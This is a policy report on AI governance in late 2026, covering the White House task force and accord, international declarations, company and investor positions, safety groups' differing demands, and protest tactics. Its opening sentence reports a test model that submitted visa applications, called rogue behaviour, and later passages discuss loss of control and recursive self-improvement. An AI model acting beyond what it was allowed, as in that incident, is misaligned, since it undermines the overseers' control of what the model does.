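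After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force took its first action, telling all AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not announce a penalty, and a president can't create one without Congress.

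The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last of these topics is the closest to the organisations' main fear. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

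Michael is in charge of building a system through which companies would warn the government of break-ins and similar problems. Officials could learn much more from it than from state incident reports. But Anthropic would be reporting its failures to a senior official of the Pentagon, which has designated the company a supply-chain risk. A company in that position may well be tempted to report as little as it can.

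On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on dates for the accord, which previously had none. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

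Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, because there are so few. Illinois gave companies until 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to count evaluators they already work with, such as METR, because the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. The deadline will probably change more at companies that have given fewer outsiders access.

### What binds American companies

A company could ignore the June framework, the accord and the December deadlines without breaking any law, but it would be taking a political risk, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. Those controls were binding. California's disclosure law is binding too, and those of New York and Illinois will be from 1 January 2027. American companies that sell models in Europe also have to obey the EU's AI Act. Ordinary laws against hacking still apply, and the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise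 prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote the four layers into its framework would have to follow them until it changed the framework. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that announced an audit and never had one.

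According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. If Congress did this without adding federal duties, frontier developers would have fewer legal obligations than they have now.

### The Norway–Finland call

On 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders, Norway and Finland published a statement asking for more control over frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

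- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluators.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability.

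The list published that day had Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other counts vary slightly, partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day.

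The first request is oddly worded because it is addressed to companies, which can't make their own tests mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring them. The European Commission is an exception, since it can already fine developers and order models off the European market. The proposed institution would be much weaker than the one in MIRI's treaty. It could call a meeting when a model passed a threshold, but the statement does not suggest that it could stop anyone from training the model.

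FLI was pleased that so many leaders had taken up the subject but wanted more than declarations. Aguirre welcomed the appeals for pacing and coordination and listed the laws he thought every country should pass immediately. The signatories could pass some of those laws without waiting for the United States or China, particularly the one excluding unsafe companies from their markets.

### The Paris declaration

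France, which had not signed the September call, joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Unlike the earlier statement, it also had signatures from companies and civil society. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the signatories on that day:

| Group | Signatories on 9 November 2026 |
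|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |
| Civil society | LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, the French research institute Ifri |

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had not signed the declaration, and neither had the United States, China or the UK. It remained open to new signatures.

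The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except for sensitive material, in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would be useful because companies now report test results in different ways, so an outsider often can't tell whether two models' results differ because one model is more dangerous or because one test was harder.

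They also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with evaluation by independent third parties. The effect of this commitment depends on the country. The United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic have few rules to comply with at home so far. The commitment would matter more if Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act, because the companies would find it harder to oppose standards they had already promised to obey.

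### The United States, China and Britain at the UN

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the rejection at the Security Council the next day. Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

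China took the opposite position at the same meeting and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). This has been its official line for several years. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control and objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

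China supports global governance of AI, but that does not mean it supports a halt. Its proposals emphasise sharing technology with poorer countries and ending restrictions such as the American controls on chip exports. MIRI's treaty would need China to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, which China does not offer in these documents. Still, a government that says it wants an international body is easier to negotiate with than one that rejects the idea, as the United States currently does.

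China also has a domestic system close to licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mostly govern what chatbots tell people, including about politics, and they don't apply to models a company uses only internally. Still, they show that a government can make AI developers wait for permission without ending its AI industry, though few safety organisations would want to copy the censorship.

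Britain's position is between the two. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI companies were saying they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027, and to aim for a single set of global safety standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global agreement. But the G20 normally works by consensus and includes the United States, so Britain will have to either change the US administration's mind or accept a much vaguer text.

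### What the companies want

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council on 23 September at a meeting France had convened. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and both he and Amodei asked governments to set safeguards and to prevent any one company or country from controlling the technology. Amodei made the most specific requests. He wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for preventing misuse and loss of control. Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, noted that this put the companies directly at odds with Trump.

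The companies' leaders had published competing plans in July for what they wanted from Washington. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarises them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release. These reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese companies build powerful open-weight models.

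Both plans are compatible with much of what the safety organisations want, but the details could make them weak. A body that depends on the industry for money may hesitate to fail the industry's best products. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model, so mandatory testing does not necessarily give a regulator much power to act on the results.

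OpenAI has mostly asked for the means to slow down later. Altman spoke to the White House about building tools to pace AI development, which he thinks governments should control rather than any one company. In November he and Brockman also suggested agreed limits on capability. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

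Meta and Nvidia are more worried about a small group controlling AI. Mark Zuckerberg argues that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would prevent a few companies and governments from holding all the power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that open models help American developers and give defenders more tools against hackers. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter he organised in support of open models. He has also urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

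Zuckerberg's argument works best if people can control the systems he wants to distribute. If they can't, distributing them widely would create more places where something could go wrong. Huang's rule suits small, repeated harms such as fraud or biased hiring, because legislators can see the damage and respond, but it offers no protection against a disaster that happens once. Huang may still be right about the value of open models to defenders, though Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry and so benefits commercially from having as many developers as possible.

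xAI's position is harder to pin down because Musk's has moved. He signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047 in 2024, but has more recently warned that too much regulation could stifle growth. His company was one of the three that agreed in May to let CAISI test their models.

### Investors and others who oppose new rules

Many of the strongest opponents of new rules are investors. Shortly before Trump signed the June order, Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". He thought the country could win the race with China only by removing obstacles that state legislatures and politicians in Washington had created. Andreessen Horowitz, which backs Leading the Future, agrees with him about the state legislatures. One of its founders, Marc Andreessen, made a moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing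 AI down would lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented.

Andreessen is right that delay has victims. If it puts off a cure by a year, the people who die in that year matter as much as those killed in an accident. But the argument applies much more to a general halt than to an audit or a month of testing, which would delay a cure by little or nothing. It also holds only if the technology stays under control, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thought there was even a 1% chance of extinction would have to weigh the lives saved by speed against an expected loss of about 80 million people, 1% of everyone alive.

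The argument about China became stronger in July, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as the best American ones. If American rules made American models worse or delayed them, users could download a Chinese one. Amodei instead concludes from the same event that controls on chips should be tighter. Investors who oppose rules on models may find that chip controls are the regulation most likely to pass, because they restrain a rival rather than an American company.

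### The organisations' demands compared with what exists

The table compares the organisations' six main demands with what governments and companies had accepted by early December 2026. The companies are the six that signed the White House Accord.

| Demand | What companies accept | What governments have endorsed | What is law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | No company supports one; some have promised to stop if they can't operate their technology safely | Neither the September call nor the US government supports one | None |
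| Treaty | OpenAI and Anthropic want common international standards, but not a halt | 20 countries and the European Commission want to explore an institution; China wants global governance; the US rejects it | No treaty limits AI development |
| Limit on pace | OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed limits and briefly delayed training | The US rejects a pause; the September call does not ask for a limit | None |
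| Licence | Anthropic wants mandatory testing; Google DeepMind wants a standards body whose reviews might become binding | The September call asks for mandatory testing before release; the June order rules out using its process as a licence | China requires assessment and registration of many public AI services; the EU can withdraw models; the US has used export controls |
| Audit | All six promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December | The White House Accord, the September call and the Paris declaration all support outside evaluation | Illinois, from 2028 |
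| Liability | The accord does not include it | The Paris signatories endorsed "responsibility and accountability" in general terms | Ordinary tort law; new EU product liability rules from 9 December 2026 |

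## Where the organisations disagree with one another

Six of the nine organisations in the table below signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, but otherwise they want very different things. The entries come from the organisations' own proposals, letters, lawsuits and endorsements of bills. "No stated position" means only that those documents don't contain one. Several entries in the last column refer to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 attack on Anthropic that people signed as individuals. The liability entries for March 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its principles.

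| Organisation | Prohibition | Treaty | Limit on pace | Licensing | Disclosure laws | Liability | Work with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Until scientists and the public agree, Oct 2025 | Welcomed calls for coordination, Sept 2026 | Halt recursive self-improvement, Sept 2026 | Before development and release, Sept 2026 | Supported SB 53, 2025 | Strict for catastrophes, July 2026 | Told Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, Nov 2026 |
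| MIRI | Worldwide, by treaty, Nov 2025 | Led by the US and China, Nov 2025 | Caps on training compute, Nov 2025 | Inspectors approve mid-sized training runs, Nov 2025 | No stated position | No stated position | President signed against Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
| ControlAI | National bans, 2024 and 2026 | Led by the US, 2026 | Ban on AI that improves AI, 2024 | For other powerful models, 2024 | No stated position | Accountability in principle, Mar 2026 | Founder signed against Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
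| PauseAI | Temporary, until safety is guaranteed, 2024 | All UN members, 2024 | Pause above GPT-4's level, 2024 | Approval to train and deploy, 2024 | No stated position | Accountability in principle, Mar 2026 | Founder signed against Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
| CAIS and its Action Fund | Until scientists and the public agree, 2026 | Slowdown by agreement, 2026 | Slowdown, no figure, 2026 | Binding standards and audits, Sept 2026 | Not enough alone, Sept 2026 | Duty of reasonable care, 2024 | Organised the statement against Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
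| ARI | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | Binding standards and audits, Sept 2026 | Not enough alone, Sept 2026 | Studied lawsuits combined with legal protection, 2025 | No stated position |
| Encode | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | Binding standards and audits, Sept 2026 | Co-sponsored SB 53, 2025 | Duty of reasonable care, 2024 | No stated position |
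| Secure AI Project | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | Binding standards and audits, Sept 2026 | Co-sponsored SB 53, 2025 | No stated position | No stated position |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Something "more measured" than the Sanders-Casar ban, Sept 2026 | US–China agreement, Sept 2026 | Asked a court to halt new models, Nov 2026 | Binding standards and audits, Sept 2026 | Not enough alone, Sept 2026 | Accountability in principle, Mar 2026 | Sued five companies, Nov 2026 |

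The Senate letter is the best evidence of common ground, because groups that want a ban and groups that write state disclosure bills both signed it. ControlAI and PauseAI did not sign, and MIRI's only signatory, Malo Bourgon, signed for himself. All three organisations have proposed stricter rules than the letter requests, so the missing signatures don't show that they oppose binding standards. An organisation can leave a letter unsigned because nobody asked it to sign, because it is a charity and has to limit its lobbying, or because it dislikes one sentence. A gap in the table isn't necessarily a sign of disagreement either, because a group that spends its year on state bills has little reason to publish a view on a treaty.

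### A ban or the strongest law that can pass

MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development outright. ARI, Encode and Secure AI Project put most of their effort into bills that a legislature might pass soon. FLI and CAIS do both.

People who demand a ban think smaller measures may do nothing about the main danger. If MIRI is right that nobody can yet make a superintelligence safe, a company could publish an honest safety plan, hire an auditor and still build a superintelligence that kills everyone. Modest requests can also make the warning harder to believe. A senator who is told that AI might end humanity, but is asked only to require an annual audit, may conclude that the lobbyist doesn't believe the warning either.

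Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, argues that campaigners should win agreement on the principle before working out the legal definitions. He compares this to the laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators worked out who counts as a child only after most people had agreed that there should be a ban.

Supporters of modest laws can point to California, where the stronger SB 1047 was vetoed and the milder SB 53 is in force. These laws can also create things a ban would need, such as inspectors, a register of developers and records of past incidents. CAISI, with its $15 million budget, could not enforce a ban if Congress passed one now.

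Suppose a campaign for a ban has a 2% chance of success, and the ban would remove 80% of the risk of catastrophe. A campaign for a licensing law has a 30% chance, and the law would remove 5% of the risk.

- Expected reduction from the campaign for a ban: 2% × 80% = 1.6% of the risk
- Expected reduction from the campaign for licensing: 30% × 5% = 1.5% of the risk

The campaigns are about equally valuable on these invented numbers. Licensing would be the better cause if it removed 10% of the risk, and the ban would be better if licensing removed almost none, as MIRI expects. The size of the risk doesn't affect the comparison, because the value of each campaign is calculated as a share of it. So this disagreement probably has less to do with how certain the organisations are about extinction than with whether they think partial safeguards work.

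The calculation treats the campaigns as independent, and much of the time they nearly are. FLI pursued both kinds of law in September without contradicting itself. The campaigns conflict when a deal requires giving something up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. A group that wants the strongest law that can pass still has to decide when a law is too weak to justify the concessions.

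### Tegmark's two camps

In the same post, Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country did. People in Camp B think nobody should race. Members of both camps signed CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark wanted FLI's 2025 statement to make the difference between the camps visible, and he offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, but none of them signed.

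A legislator can't tell from the label "AI safety" whether someone wants a superintelligence built carefully (Camp A) or not built at all (Camp B). Tegmark says that decision-makers often ask him only whether he wants to speed AI up or slow it down. He also thinks Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B favours binding standards like those for medicines.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls his framing counterproductive and proposes distinguishing two plans instead of two groups of people. One commenter on Tegmark's post did not object to discussing a major disagreement, but disliked a title that asked people to choose a side. Another thought polarisation had large downsides, and that Tegmark could have argued against racing without sorting people into camps. Some commenters defended him, including one who wrote that the norms that make for good discussion are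 not always those most likely to keep people alive, and that "sometimes you have to shame people".

Tegmark is right that governments can't both race and refuse to race, but this is a poor way to classify people, as his critics say. Someone can campaign for a treaty and also work on controlling AI systems in case there isn't one. An informal poll of users of an effective altruism forum suggests that many people fall between the camps. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers come from it. Of the 39 voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Another 31% preferred other kinds of regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The exact percentages mean little because the sample is tiny and self-selected.

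The link between an organisation's camp and the policies it supports has also weakened since 2025. Anthropic is as clear an example of Camp A as any, but it has called for mandatory safety testing and supported Illinois's audit law. Its leaked draft bill gives some reason to doubt that it wants the testing to be strict.

### Bengio's advice to leave

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

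A month later, in his letter *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) urged the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to follow Coxon. He said he wasn't judging those who stay, and he accepted that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a company must reach recursive self-improvement before China or a rival does, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

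Bengio was recruiting as well as warning. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to design AI that won't scheme against people, and he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. A researcher who leaves therefore has somewhere to go, which would have been less true a few years ago, and Bengio's interest in recruiting doesn't make his advice wrong.

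Bengio himself doubts that governments will regulate AI in time. If he is right, the people inside the companies may be the last ones able to notice a dangerous model and object to it, which is the best reason for them to stay. A company that loses a worried researcher will also hire a replacement, who may worry less. The July petition for tools to slow AI down carried weight largely because its signers still worked in the industry.

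But staying has drawbacks too. A respected safety team helps a company attract staff, customers and investors, even if managers ignore its advice. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people make their own work as safe as they can because they assume the race will go on. One person leaving changes little, but a hundred leaving together could delay a model. Tegmark suggested that employees who were afraid to sign FLI's statement could promise to sign once a certain number of colleagues had done the same. Researchers could promise to resign on the same terms.

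A third option is to work for an evaluator such as METR, whose staff can examine a company's models without working for the company. Evaluators depend on the company for access, though, so someone who wants to criticise it freely may still be better off working elsewhere.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published a short statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but races to achieve it first, uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges. CAIS also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The share sale went ahead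 and raised more than $81 billion, a record.

The Future of Life Institute made a more detailed case on the same day. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and the company's share-sale filing, which disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Aguirre wanted the company to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

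Nate Soares of MIRI was less sure that building the technology is always wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (writing as So8res, 2026), he said he had no confident answer to whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complained that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him whether AI could kill all humans.

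Later that month, an Anthropic spokesperson answered this kind of criticism, telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could also succeed commercially. There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic's in 2023, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about a month after Anthropic gave METR's staff similar access. But rivals can copy Anthropic's speed just as easily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

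The charge of inconsistency is largely fair, because a company that says recursive self-improvement might be uncontrollable should not present it to investors as an advantage. The claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, because the company publicly explained why it was dropping its commitment to pause. The phrase "not a safe AI company" also does not mean that Anthropic is less safe than the others. FLI itself gave Anthropic the highest grade of any developer in its July 2025 report card, although that was only a C+. CAIS singled Anthropic out because it is the one that presents itself as a safety company.

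People who want very different things signed the statement, which accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the founders of ControlAI and PauseAI. FLI thinks the regulation Anthropic wants is too weak, while someone who dislikes AI laws could sign because Anthropic wants any regulation at all. The mix of signers probably made the statement more newsworthy, but it leaves legislators without an agreed remedy.

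Nobody from ARI, Encode or Secure AI Project was on the list that CAIS published on 18 November, but their absence doesn't show that they approve of Anthropic. Encode's Nathan Calvin had been one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft bill a month earlier. Anthropic has funded Public First, which ARI's Brad Carson helps to lead, so it might be awkward for him to sign whatever he thinks of the company.

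Other ties between the organisations and the companies do not follow the sides in the dispute. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, was an early investor in Anthropic. Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has advised Musk's xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

### Unions, churches and parents' groups

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is the organisations' most ambitious attempt to find allies outside their own field. Its backers wrote it in a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). Its 34 principles fall under five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Two themes cover human control and concentrated power, two cover people's experience and freedom, and the last covers corporate accountability.

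AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* highlights the declaration's call for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause harm, a ban on superintelligence until there is consensus that it is safe, and mandatory shutdown mechanisms for any advanced AI. More than 200 organisations had signed within about a week. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Parents RISE!, alongside those of ControlAI, PauseAI and the Alliance for Secure AI.

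Allies like these have members in every legislator's district, which AI safety groups mostly lack. They can also persuade in ways that a computer scientist can't. Parents, for example, campaigned for New York's RAISE Act in 2025. At least one ally, a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative, has gone well beyond backing the declaration and joined the November lawsuit against five AI companies.

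The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also had evidence that the principles were popular. In its February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely American voters, more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. But the poll asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and few voters would choose less human oversight. The answers also don't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

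The members of a wide coalition may have different priorities. An actors' union could support all 34 principles but care mainly about studios replacing its members with AI. If Congress offered strong protections for children who use chatbots in return for overriding state laws on frontier models, a parents' group might reasonably accept, but an organisation worried about extinction would lose some of the few laws that address its concern. The coalition could also divide by party, since Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America may agree that AI companies have too much power but disagree about which federal agency should restrain them.

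The safety groups have given up little so far. The declaration lists its principle against a superintelligence race third, before anything about jobs or families. The Senate letter, which several of the same groups signed, mentions extra safety requirements for children's chatbots but does not include them in its minimum demands. The coalition will face a harder test when a bill gives some members what they want and others nothing.

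### Lobbying, mass campaigns and blockades

ControlAI briefs lawmakers privately, CAIS recruits YouTube creators, and PauseAI organises street protests. These methods can support one another, since a lawmaker who hears an argument in a meeting is more likely to act on it if voters are also writing letters. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon was among the speakers.

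Stop AI, an activist group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, goes further and wants a permanent ban on AGI, not only on superintelligence. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Supporters of this kind of civil disobedience argue that obstructing a company that is endangering everyone's life is proportionate, and that a trial brings the argument before a jury and the press. In November 2025 a representative of the San Francisco public defender's office, which was defending some of the members, served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event.

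Research on climate protests provides some evidence that blockades can increase support for more moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The increase was small, and Friends of the Earth was already well known, whereas most people have never heard of any AI safety organisation. They might not distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, so a blockade that annoyed them could harm both.

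The danger of being confused with a more extreme group became clearer in late 2025. One of Stop AI's leaders said that a co-founder had punched him in a dispute over the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared a few days later. Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that he might attack the company, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and the co-founder was still missing in July 2026.

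Stop AI describes itself as non-violent, and its warning to OpenAI supports that description. PauseAI tells its protesters to be peaceful and obey the law, so it does not organise blockades. The groups also have a practical reason to reject violence. An attack on one laboratory would not stop its competitors, and would make it much easier for governments to treat every critic of AI as a security threat.

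Some critics have accused Yudkowsky of encouraging attacks because he supports air strikes on rogue data centres. He accepts governments using force to uphold an agreement but rejects individuals using it on their own. This is consistent, since most people who want the police to enforce laws don't want their neighbours to do it. But someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may not find the distinction persuasive, so the organisations with the most frightening predictions have the most reason to keep repeating it.
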